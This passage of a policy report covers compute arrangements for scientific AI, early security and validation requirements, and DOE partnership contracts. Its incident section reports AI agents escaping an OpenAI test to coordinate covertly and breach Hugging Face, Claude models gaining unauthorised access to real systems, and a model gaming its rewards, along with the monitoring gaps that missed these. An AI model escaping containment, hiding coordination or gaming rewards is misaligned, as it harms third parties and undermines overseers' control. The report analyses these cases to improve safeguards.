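The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, as Government Executive (2026) reported. In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). NSF says the centre will coordinate the contributors, run the national portal and bring together computing, data, models and tools.

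The award covers operations and coordination, but not research or infrastructure such as new computers, according to GrantExec's grant listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. So although NAIRR is now a permanent organisation, its computing capacity still depends on what agencies and companies choose to offer. The company credits for the Genesis Mission have the same weakness.

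A pool gives a small team a cheap way to test whether an idea works. It suits long projects less well, because the team may have to reapply when its allocation runs out and move its software to a different contributor's machine.

Britain combines a shared pool of computers with public ownership. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national set of computers that researchers and small companies can apply to use. Because the government funds the main machine, it can plan the pool's capacity several years ahead.

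### Buying time in a commercial data centre

The European Union plans to support up to seven AI gigafactories, commercial data centres that would each hold accelerators equivalent to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full size. JUPITER in Germany, the EU's most powerful existing public AI facility, has the equivalent of about 24,000. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, set out the terms in its *Tender Specifications* (2026).

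Under the gigafactory tender, the EU and member states are customers, though politicians often describe the gigafactories as joint investments. A consortium of companies pays to build and run each site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU and member states buy a guaranteed share of the computing time for five years at an agreed price. They pay only once the site is ready and has passed a technical audit, so the companies bear the cost if construction is late or fails. The advance order should help the companies raise money.

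EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* described an earlier plan that was more favorable to bidders, in which consortia could choose between payment over time and public money up front for the computing equipment. The final terms protect taxpayers better but require bidders to raise more private money before they earn anything.

The tender divides the sites into two sizes:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
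|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerators at first (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Accelerators at full size (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. EU funding for the first phase adds up to €1 billion across all seven sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, counts roughly that amount as committed out of a plan worth €30 billion. The second phase depends on an EU budget that does not begin until 2028.

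Even then, a site may not receive the full amount, because the EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion, which is more than the low-end estimate for an entire site.

The public buyers get some control. An EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, staff must run the core systems from within the EU, and a public body must approve major changes of ownership. But American cloud companies may rent part of a site and run it without meeting the same sovereignty rules, although user screening covers the whole site. The tender does not require a site to handle classified data.

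Two of the terms are weak from a research laboratory's point of view. A consortium has to provide a single large block of computing, the kind needed to train a big model, only on a "best-efforts" basis. In the second phase, the price per unit of performance may not rise above the original bid, but it does not have to fall, so it will become expensive relative to the market if chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

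The gigafactories also leave Europe dependent on foreign chips, at least at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, to help consortia obtain hardware. Bidders are expected to be running European-controlled software within four years of opening, but they are only encouraged to use European chips.

Bidding for the gigafactories has been delayed repeatedly. The original deadline was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies have lost interest, because bidders for large contracts often submit close to the deadline. Earlier, 77 projects had come forward when the Commission expected four or five.

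In November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed time to finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable and said she hoped projects could start within a year (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). A manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory, said another unexpected postponement did not look very professional (Lupa.cz, *Sliby vs. realita*).

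If the Commission chooses the winners in 2027 and they use the full 18 months allowed for setup, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028 or later. A project that needs computing power in 2027 will have to find it elsewhere.

### What an hour of computing costs

An owner pays for a machine whether or not anyone uses it, so the cost of each useful hour depends heavily on how busy the machine is. For example, an accelerator that costs $50,000 to buy and $8,000 a year to run, including electricity, cooling and staff, would cost $90,000 over a five-year life of 43,800 hours.

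- At 80% use, an hour costs $90,000 ÷ 35,040, or about $2.57.
- At 40% use, it costs $90,000 ÷ 17,520, or about $5.14.

The break-even level of use is $2.05, the cost of an owned hour at 100% use, divided by the hourly rental price. Above that level, owning is cheaper than renting. The rental prices below are also illustrative. Real prices vary with the chip, the region and the length of the commitment, so a buyer should use a current written quote for an equivalent chip.

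| Rental price per hour | Owning is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| $2.50 | 82% use |
| $3.00 | 68% use |
| $4.00 | 51% use |
| $6.00 | 34% use |

If renting costs less than $2.05 an hour, it is cheaper however busy the owner's machine would be.

The hourly cost also depends on the accelerator's assumed lifetime. At 80% use, an hour costs $3.52 if the accelerator is obsolete after three years. If it lasts seven years, as Frontera did, the cost falls to $2.16, although by then the accelerator does much less work per hour than a new one.

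Isambard-AI, a real system, cost £225 million to build and will cost £75 million to run over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. Across its 5,448 chips, that comes to £1.57 per chip-hour at 80% use and £3.14 at 40%. Running costs are a quarter of the total, compared with 44% in the illustrative case. A laboratory with expensive electricity, or one that counts all its staff time, could be closer to 44%.

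Oak Ridge seems to expect Lux to be busy. TechRadar estimates from the published specifications that Lux has about 504 nodes, which could provide 4.4 million node-hours a year if they ran continuously. Oak Ridge plans to allocate 3.5 million, or about 80% of that. The Genesis Mission's half of that allocation comes to 14 million accelerator-hours a year, worth $36 million at the illustrative price of $2.57 per accelerator-hour. That is slightly more than the entire five-year budget of NAIRR's operations centre.

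### Which arrangement suits which project

The sensitivity of the data rules out some options regardless of cost. Classified work belongs on a machine that the government owns and operates, and the Venado arrangement lets scientists use a commercial model there if they need one. A co-financed machine can suit unpublished but unclassified data, provided the laboratory keeps the company's users away from it. Shared pools are best for data that a team could publish, because each contributor has its own machines and rules. A commercial data centre can serve a company's confidential research if the contract is strict enough.

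A laboratory that can keep its accelerators busy around the clock for five years will usually pay less per hour by owning them than by renting. A university that needs a few thousand hours for one paper should apply to a shared pool. Co-financing suits a laboratory with enough steady work for half of a large machine but not all of it.

Many laboratories have both steady work and occasional peaks. Suppose one needs 1,000 accelerators for ten months of the year and 3,000 for the other two. Buying 3,000 would cost $54 million a year on the illustrative figures, and they would be busy only 44% of the time. Buying 1,000 and renting the other 2,000 for two months at $4 an hour each would cost about $30 million. This works only if the laboratory is allowed to send the extra work to an outside machine, so it should separate its sensitive jobs from the rest before deciding how many accelerators to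 buy.

A project that expects to change supplier should be wary of long commitments. Owning a machine ties a laboratory to one family of chips for five years or more, and co-financing ties it more tightly because the chip designer is also its partner. The five-year gigafactory contracts are no more flexible for the public buyers. A short rental contract lets a team leave when something better appears. A pool offers several suppliers, but the team has to manage any move between them itself. A laboratory that runs a company's model on a government machine can replace the model and keep the hardware, unless it has built its tools around features that only one developer offers.

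## Why settle security and validation before the work begins

When a project chooses its computers, it also makes some of its security decisions, such as who can reach the machine and who can change its software. Supporters of early design want the partners to make the remaining security decisions, and agree on how they will check the results, before work starts. They have four main reasons: some losses are permanent, early choices limit later ones, every partner gives an attacker another way in, and outside evaluators may need access that a signed contract does not give them. The evidence for these claims varies in strength, and they do not all require decisions by the same point in the project.

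### Losses and choices that are hard to reverse

A laboratory cannot recall stolen model weights or unpublished data, because it cannot know how many copies exist. This is a strong reason to have protection working before the first sensitive file is transferred, which may be months after the project starts. A team that begins with published data can use those months to finish the security arrangements for sensitive files.

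Existing data can also become unusable for validation once a model is trained on it, because a fair test needs measurements that were not used in training. Suppose a laboratory has swelling measurements for 400 alloy samples (an illustrative figure). If it holds back 80 before training, it loses only some training data and can later compare the model's predictions with those measurements. If the developer trains on all 400, the laboratory has to irradiate new samples, which could take months or years in a test reactor.

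The format of the data matters for a similar reason. A later team can judge how far to trust a reading if each record includes the instrument's calibration and margin of error. If the laboratory drops those fields when it converts the data, that team will have to search for the original records.

Networks are easier to join than to separate because people soon depend on the connection. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described a related problem in US weapons, where connecting a new, well-protected system to an old, poorly protected one puts the new one at risk.

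The best evidence that early choices limit later ones comes from contracts. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), examined five weapons programmes and found that three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Some of these later gained vague requirements. Contractors have to meet only the terms in the contract, and the Defense Department warns in its guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

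### How partners add risk

CSIS makes the fullest case for building security into shared science infrastructure early. The nuclear weapons laboratories keep their classified systems on closed networks, but much of the related work, including AI training and cloud collaboration, happens in more open settings. As the laboratories strengthen their defences, attackers have more reason to target a university or company that holds some of the same data. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

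CSIS also worries that a government might mistake an intruder who only wanted a company's model for one spying on nuclear weapons, and retaliate far more strongly than it would for ordinary theft.

Before anyone had designed the shared American Science Cloud, CSIS argued that its designers should treat security as a core requirement, as important as letting different institutions' systems work together. Members would have to pass rigorous approval and identity checks before seeing laboratory data, and the most sensitive data would stay at the laboratories. CSIS also wanted Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats and the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. Those two measures would help at any time, but the cloud's access rules are much easier to set before thousands of scientists depend on it.

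The Silk Typhoon example shows that stolen credentials are a real danger, but it doesn't show that better early design would have stopped the group. CSIS also doesn't estimate how much risk each partner adds. If each organisation had, for illustration, a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach among *n* organisations would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 28% for 16 organisations, the size of the MOAT-Core accelerator project, and 49% for 33, the size of the Prometheus nuclear project. Real breaches are not independent, since many organisations use the same suppliers.

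A breach does less harm if the affected partner has little worth stealing. If only three of the 33 organisations can reach the restricted data, the chance of a breach at one of those three is about 6%. Partners should therefore decide who needs which data before they give anyone access, because taking access away from a scientist who relies on it is much harder than withholding it at the start.

### Whether late fixes cost more

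Many engineers believe that an error costs far more to fix late in a project than early. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces this belief to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described the effect in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm used data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. His chart showed the cost of a fix rising about 100-fold in larger projects, even before the customer received the software.

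Nearly every later citation that Menzies and colleagues found led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only one used real project data and several were made-up examples. Engineers at IBM and Toshiba provided some other support, reporting ratios of more than 100 to 1 on large projects, but they did not provide the raw data.

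Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had recorded when each error entered the software, when they removed it and how long they worked on it. An error in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve at the first review and 24 minutes during system testing. For design errors, the median rose from 11 minutes to 13. The only statistically significant increase was for planning errors. Those that survived until the testing of individual program units took three times as long to resolve as those that developers caught at once.

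The study has important limits. A typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method that emphasises catching errors early, and two of the study's authors worked for the institute that developed it. The data stopped before delivery, so they don't cover the cost of fixes once customers are using the software. The study is good evidence against a universal 100-fold rule, but much weaker evidence about a platform that hundreds of institutions share for years. Menzies and colleagues accept that late changes to a system's basic architecture may still be very expensive. They contrast the design of an aircraft carrier, which is hard to change, with the software for its radar displays.

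The more that waiting raises the cost of a precaution, the more precautions are worth taking early. If we ignore any harm in the meantime, an early precaution is worth taking when the chance of needing it is greater than its early cost divided by its late cost. That threshold is 1% if waiting multiplies the cost by 100, but 50% if waiting only doubles it. A planner who believes the 100-fold figure will therefore accept almost any proposed rule.

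GAO studied much larger systems than Menzies and colleagues did. It said in 2018 that adding cybersecurity late is harder and costlier than designing it in, but it did not measure the difference. GAO found that until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that they had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. GAO did not compare programmes with and without early requirements, so its findings do not show how many of these weaknesses an early requirement would have prevented.

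The aircraft carrier comparison is the most useful part of this evidence for AI research. A program that converts files or displays results is much like the software in the 171 projects, and a team can fix most of its faults as they appear. The shared network and the location of the model weights are more like the carrier's hull, which is hard to change once it is built.

Neither study covers the training that developers may lose when they find a flaw in a model. They cannot edit bad behavior out of a model as they would correct a line of code, so they may have to return to an earlier version. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after noticing that a model had learned to game its rewards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If it had noticed three weeks later, it would probably have had to discard much more.

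### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used flaws in a shared internal service to exchange messages and get online.

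One OpenAI team had seen an agent do both in late May. When the shared service went down in early July, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI restarted the tests after rebuilding the service. The agents began their main attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

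A general requirement to isolate the tests would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI already intended to isolate them and had checked the test environment, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

A requirement to monitor every test might have prevented the breach. OpenAI had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

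Requiring the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get would have been harder, because evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose to learn what a model could do without them. Yet in a later experiment, ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls made the model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

The tasks also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident were among those 198. Evaluators could have checked beforehand that each task had a solution, or given the agents a way to stop.

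The most promising early requirement would have been a simple rule that anyone who saw a model reach the internet without permission had to tell someone with the power to stop the tests. This rule would have given OpenAI about six weeks to act and would have cost very little.

OpenAI says the repairs caused "significant cost and delays" but gives no figures. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (training models to do what people intend). On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI would have incurred some of the cost anyway, because it was also strengthening its controls for a more capable model, Astra.

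### Incidents in tests of Anthropic's models

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began to review its test records two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests ran in a third party's environment, where someone had left internet access on by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none. The earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office that cites Anthropic's account.

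An early requirement would very probably have helped here, because the models did not have to defeat any barrier and someone only needed to check the connection before each test. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration every time, state the limits of the exercise in the instructions and monitor the model as it works.

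But Anthropic had been working hard on security well before it found these cases. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic later concluded that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties. Any partnership could make the same mistake, because when one organisation supplies the model and another runs the test, each can assume the other has checked the connection.

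Government involvement doesn't remove the problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The test gave the model internet access by design, so a rule requiring isolation from the internet would not have applied. A clear limit on which systems the model could interact with, together with a monitor able to halt the test, might have prevented the actions.

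After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work had not resumed by 31 August. The company had moved the 150 engineers months earlier, so their move should not be counted among the effects of these incidents.

Prevention was also disruptive. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for reviewing them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That freeze was not obviously less disruptive than the several weeks of paused training that followed the July disclosures. The case for prevention therefore depends mostly on the harm it avoids, including harm to organisations that never agreed to take part in a test.

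### Access for outside evaluators

The Hugging Face incident also tests the claim that partners should agree early on evaluators' access. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

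Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, so the investigation excluded the weeks when an earlier response could have done the most good. OpenAI also decided what to redact from the investigators' report, although they say that, apart from exceptions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

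METR has since asked for much broader access in serious cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers ignored their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results.

Outsiders can get useful access after an incident if the company is willing, but the company then sets the terms when it has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding. A public funder that wants to be able to investigate without the company's agreement has to secure that right before an incident happens.

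### Reasons not to fix every rule at the start

The strongest argument against early rules is that nobody knows all the threats in advance. OpenAI's agents used flaws that the company's engineers had not found. Anthropic says its audits before release did not predict that its models would misbehave this severely. If a developer with full access to its own model did not foresee the problem, a laboratory writing requirements a year earlier had little chance of doing so.

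Rules can also become impractical. Officials at one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months. At Anthropic, a review process that had grown with each new model was falling behind by spring 2026 because staff were creating training environments faster than reviewers could vet them.

Writing security and validation rules before the work begins takes time. A three-month security approval would use up a third of a nine-month Genesis Mission award. Waiting for official guidance could take far longer. In March 2021 GAO recommended that the military services explain how to put cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The Army published its guidance a year later, but the Navy does not expect to finish until the end of fiscal year 2028, according to GAO.

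Finally, a written rule can make people think they are safe when nobody has checked that it works. One weapons programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same weaknesses to take control. Another system gave users different levels of access but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

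AI companies have had similar failures. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, and 133 million of those conversations took place without them.

### Setting requirements in stages

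Partners can meet many of these objections by deciding only a few things at the start and agreeing when to decide each of the rest. The table gives one possible order.

| Before the partners do this | They settle | They review it when |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the agreement | Who can stop the work and what evaluators can see | A partner joins or leaves |
| Move restricted data or model weights | Where to keep them and who can reach them | The machine or network changes |
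| Train or adapt a model | Which measurements to hold back and how much error to accept | Scientists want to use the model for something new |
| Let an AI agent run code or equipment | What the agent may touch and who monitors it | The developer supplies a stronger model |
| Give outsiders the model or its results | Which checks it must pass first | Anyone retrains the model |

Some of OpenAI's new rules depend on a model's capability, so they will cover future models without being rewritten. For any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For the stronger Astra models, it also monitors everyday use that involves tools. Anthropic's new process requires a training environment with a known fault to pass another review before staff can use it again. Both sets of rules are only months old, and it is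 too early to say how well they work.

Staging deals well with unknown threats and outdated rules, because the partners return to each decision as they learn more. It also reduces delay, since a team can start on low-risk work while it settles the rest. It does less to prevent empty paperwork, because a review can become one more form to sign. Where possible, the review should include a practical test that the laboratory's and the company's engineers run together, such as trying to reach the internet from a machine that should have no connection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which draws on experience with government testers, also recommends close work between technical teams.

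Practical tests still depend on someone acting on the results. Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A research partnership could set a similar default for its review points. If nobody has approved the next stage by the agreed date, the team would continue the current stage but not start the next one.

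## Writing the agreements

Partners need a contract to enforce the safeguards they agree on. They usually need several, because the funder, the laboratory and the company have different obligations to each other. For example, a university that leads a Genesis Mission team with a national laboratory signs one agreement with DOE and another with the laboratory. The team also needs its own terms for data and models.

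### From a first meeting to a funded project

The parties usually sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU) first. They can do so quickly because an MOU rarely binds them, but it settles none of the difficult questions. A company should therefore not send a laboratory confidential files under an MOU alone. A short nondisclosure agreement can protect the files the parties need for planning.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a binding contract for joint research. The Department of Energy's order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), which took effect in August, requires the outside party to contribute money, staff, equipment, intellectual property or other resources. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner.

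The order should make simple CRADAs faster to sign. DOE can approve a general description of work, called a master scope of work. The laboratory can then sign low-risk projects that fit it without asking DOE about each one. A laboratory that expects to try several companies' models on its materials data could ask for one scope that covers them all. Classified work needs specific approval, and a project with a foreign partner must pass a separate review first.

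A CRADA's definitions can bring a company's earlier ideas under the agreement. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026), a model agreement from the National Energy Technology Laboratory, applies its patent terms to any invention that the parties conceive "or first actually reduced to practice" during the work. Reducing an invention to practice means making it work. If a company arrives with an untested idea for an alloy and the first successful sample comes out of the laboratory's furnace, the alloy falls under the CRADA, even though the company thought of it earlier. A company that wants to keep such an idea outside the agreement should test it beforehand.

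A user-facility agreement lets researchers use an instrument such as the Advanced Light Source. One agreement can cover many visits by the same institution, so later experiments need little new paperwork. The researchers still have to compete for time on the machine. DOE facilities normally charge nothing if researchers will publish the results and full cost if they will keep them private. Partners who plan to train a model on the measurements should settle their rights to do so separately.

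Agencies can provide public money through grants or cooperative agreements. Grant recipients do the research largely on their own, while agency staff take a substantial part in research under a cooperative agreement. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they make with the money, and the government keeps a licence. The standard terms are quick to sign once the agency has chosen a winner, but they don't cover how to share a model's weights, so the partners have to decide that themselves.

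An "other transaction" is a flexible contract outside the normal rules for procurement, grants and cooperative agreements. The Department of Energy's *OT Agreement Articles* (2023) marks each article as mandatory, optional or suggested, and the parties can adapt even a mandatory article unless a statute fixes its wording. They can therefore write terms for things that older contracts rarely cover, such as model weights. Other transactions do not guarantee speed, however. The department uses them for its 2026 Genesis call, and it announced the first selections four months after opening the call, with negotiations still to come.

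### What DOE has published since the executive order

Section 5(c)(i) of Executive Order 14363 directs the Secretary of Energy to develop standard partnership frameworks, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) or other suitable agreements, and agreements on data use and model sharing. Section 5(c)(ii) requires clear policies on trade secrets and on who owns, licenses and commercialises intellectual property from the Genesis Mission, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". The Federal Register text sets deadlines for several of the Secretary's other tasks but not for these two.

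DOE's main response so far is a set of templates, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), which it posted on 2 July for teams in its funding call. Each award combines four choices:

- payment for completed milestones, or reimbursement of costs;
- full or simplified patent terms;
- open or proprietary data rights;
- a "bridge agreement" with any national laboratory on the team, with or without a data-use agreement.

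Milestone payments suit a team with enough cash to finance each stage itself, because DOE pays only after it accepts the work. DOE has ten business days to accept or reject the work and then pays within 30 days of a request. A small company or university department may need reimbursement instead.

The bridge agreement is based on the same law as a CRADA, but no money passes between the partners, because DOE funds the laboratory directly. DOE has added a clause to the operating contracts of laboratories that win awards, instead of having them sign the other transaction (Fermilab, *FFDG Prime Contract*, 2026; Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026). A company joining a laboratory's team should ask to see that clause, since the laboratory has to pass its requirements on.

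The Department of Energy (DOE) has made substantial progress towards standard frameworks for its award winners, but the clause applies only to work under this funding call. A company that lends a laboratory a model under an ordinary CRADA still has to negotiate many of the same points. The terms may also change, since DOE posted a revised set of samples on 20 July and plans another competition in fiscal year 2027.

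The July templates require all agreements within a team to be in place within 30 days of the start of the team's agreement with DOE. That is reasonable for a team of two or three, but a project with 32 partners could easily spend a month finding the right lawyers. Partners should therefore choose their main terms before anyone signs with DOE.

### Who owns inventions and models

Under the Department of Energy (DOE) templates, an organisation can own the inventions it makes. The government gets a permanent free licence to use them, including on the American Science Cloud and in developing scientific AI models. The owner must report each invention promptly and manufacture resulting products substantially in the United States, unless DOE agrees that this is not commercially feasible. If the owner breaks the manufacturing rule, DOE can take all of the owner's inventions under the agreement without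 compensation. The government can also require the owner to license an invention to someone else if the owner fails to bring it into use.

These terms largely repeat existing patent policy. Section 5(c)(ii) mentions AI-directed experiments, but the terms contain no special rule for them. US patent law accepts only human inventors, so if an AI agent proposed an alloy and a robot made and tested it, the team may have nobody to name as the inventor. Until DOE gives clearer guidance, scientists should record what they contributed at each step.

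For a fine-tuned model, which someone has made by training an existing model further, the data-use template offers three choices:

| Choice | Who owns what | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns | Whoever trains the model owns its weights | Use still depends on the original model's licence |
| Joint | The partners own the weights together | They must agree who can license the model to others |
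| Split | The laboratory owns the design and training code, the other partner owns the task-specific weights | Neither has the whole model without the other's licence |

None of these gives the government ownership of a model just because it was trained on public data. A company that fine-tunes its model on 40 years of federal measurements could own the resulting weights. The public's return then depends on the government's use rights, which depend heavily on whether the terms are open or proprietary. Open terms let the government use, change and publish any data the team delivers, which can include weights, but under proprietary terms it has to keep marked data confidential for a set period first.

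In both cases, these rights apply to data that the team *delivers*. If a project is meant to provide public access to a model, the agreement should therefore require the team to deliver the weights, not just a report about the model.

The partners must also choose who can deploy the model. If the company deploys it, then for two years DOE and the laboratory may not share unpublished material outside the government, except with contractors who keep it confidential. If DOE and the laboratory deploy it, the company may keep using the model but may not distribute it. The template gives no end date for that restriction, so a company should ask for one.

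Before DOE accepts a model, the team that built it must certify that it has enough rights in every component to run the model on the American Science Cloud. A team that has only paid for access to a closed commercial model cannot certify this. It needs the company's written permission, or a base model whose weights are already public under a suitable licence.

### Confidential data, publication and foreign partners

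Under the proprietary terms, the government may use a company's existing secrets internally and show them to certain contractors and evaluators, but the terms set no date after which it can publish them. Data that the project creates can stay protected for five years under the data-use template. Summaries, general performance results and data in published papers cannot be protected. A report that contains protected data needs the right notice, because the government may otherwise treat it as free to publish.

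Before publishing, each partner in a bridge agreement lets the other review the work. The reviewer has 30 days to object in writing, and the publishing partner must consider the objections, but the reviewer has no general veto. Protected data still has to stay out of the paper. A team whose results bear on the production or use of nuclear energy must also send them for a classification review and restrict access to them for up to 90 days, which is a third of a Phase I award.

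The export rules mostly leave each organisation responsible for its own compliance. Each organisation must report any violation to DOE immediately. Foreign nationals may need government approval before using controlled models or data, which affects many university groups because the template defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen.

The Department of Energy (DOE) seems to have tightened its rules on foreign partners during the competition. In April, its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) allowed a foreign institution to join a team and receive funds through the team's leader. The July templates bar foreign organisations from receiving funds this way unless DOE grants a waiver.

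Proprietary projects also have a "US first" rule. For two years after the project, teams need DOE's approval to give unpublished data or rights to an organisation under foreign control. The rule exempts open-source releases. A team could therefore need permission to share a model privately with a British university, but not to release it publicly, provided that the release passes export and safety checks. The exemption makes sense as support for open science, but it leaves the rule weak as protection against foreign rivals.

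### Security, evaluation and incidents

The Department of Energy data-use template requires security that matches the sensitivity of the data and model, including logs and limits on each person's access to what they need. It bars partners from putting protected data into a public AI service without the owner's approval. The milestone for building a model includes "secure-by-design principles" in square brackets, which mark wording for the parties to fill in or adapt. A team that wants security built in should replace that phrase with duties someone can check, such as keeping the model's weights on a named machine.

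Evaluators' rights are less complete. DOE, its inspector general and Congress's auditors can examine a project's records. Before releasing a model that could enable serious harm, the partners must test it by trying to make it misbehave, but they may do this themselves. These terms give an independent evaluator no right to run the model. Partners who want an independent evaluator should name one, or a way of choosing one, and state which versions it may test, whether it can switch off safeguards and who can delay its report.

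Partners must report security incidents to each other "promptly", which could mean within an hour or a week. DOE's list of reportable events includes injuries, more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment and anything likely to attract media attention. It does not mention an AI agent leaving its test environment. OpenAI's staff saw an agent do that weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It caused no damage or publicity at the time, so a similar warning might not clearly count as a reportable event. A better clause would require partners to report any unauthorised access by a person or a model within 24 hours, even if it caused no harm.

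### When a partner leaves

Either DOE or the team's leader can end their agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The laboratory and its partner can end a bridge agreement just as quickly. This keeps everyone from getting stuck in a bad project, but a nine-month project can also lose its main model or instrument within a month.

Projects that have fine-tuned a company's model face the greatest risk. The template lets partners use one another's existing models only for the project, and the owner can revoke this permission. Once permission ends, the laboratory may own fine-tuned weights that it has no right to run. If a developer left after a team had spent six months adapting its commercial model to reactor materials, a suitable exit clause would let the laboratory keep running the current version on its own machine for perhaps another 12 months, with no right to updates. That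 would give the team time to repeat the work on another model.

The template has no general rule that a departing partner must return or delete the other's data. The agreement should list where copies may exist, including backups, and require written confirmation by a fixed date that they are gone. Deleting the original files does not remove what a model has learned from them, so partners have to decide in advance whether to destroy a model trained on confidential data, lock it on one machine or let its owner keep using it.

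Agreements should also address insolvency, particularly with young AI companies. If financial trouble creates an unmanageable risk that data or inventions will reach a country such as China or Russia, DOE can treat all rights and access under the proprietary terms as ended. A laboratory that depends on a start-up should keep enough documentation to rebuild the work without the company.

### What donated credits are worth

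Companies often contribute computing credits, and the announced value can differ greatly from both what the company spends and what researchers gain. For example, a company might promise credits worth $200 million at list price. Supplying them might cost the company 40% of that price, and researchers might use only 60% of the credits before the rest expire.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
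| Promised, at list price | | $200 million |
| Company's cost if it reserves capacity for every credit | $200 million × 0.4 | $80 million |
| Company's cost if it pays only to supply credits that researchers use | $200 million × 0.6 × 0.4 | $48 million |
| Delivered, at list price | $200 million × 0.6 | $120 million |
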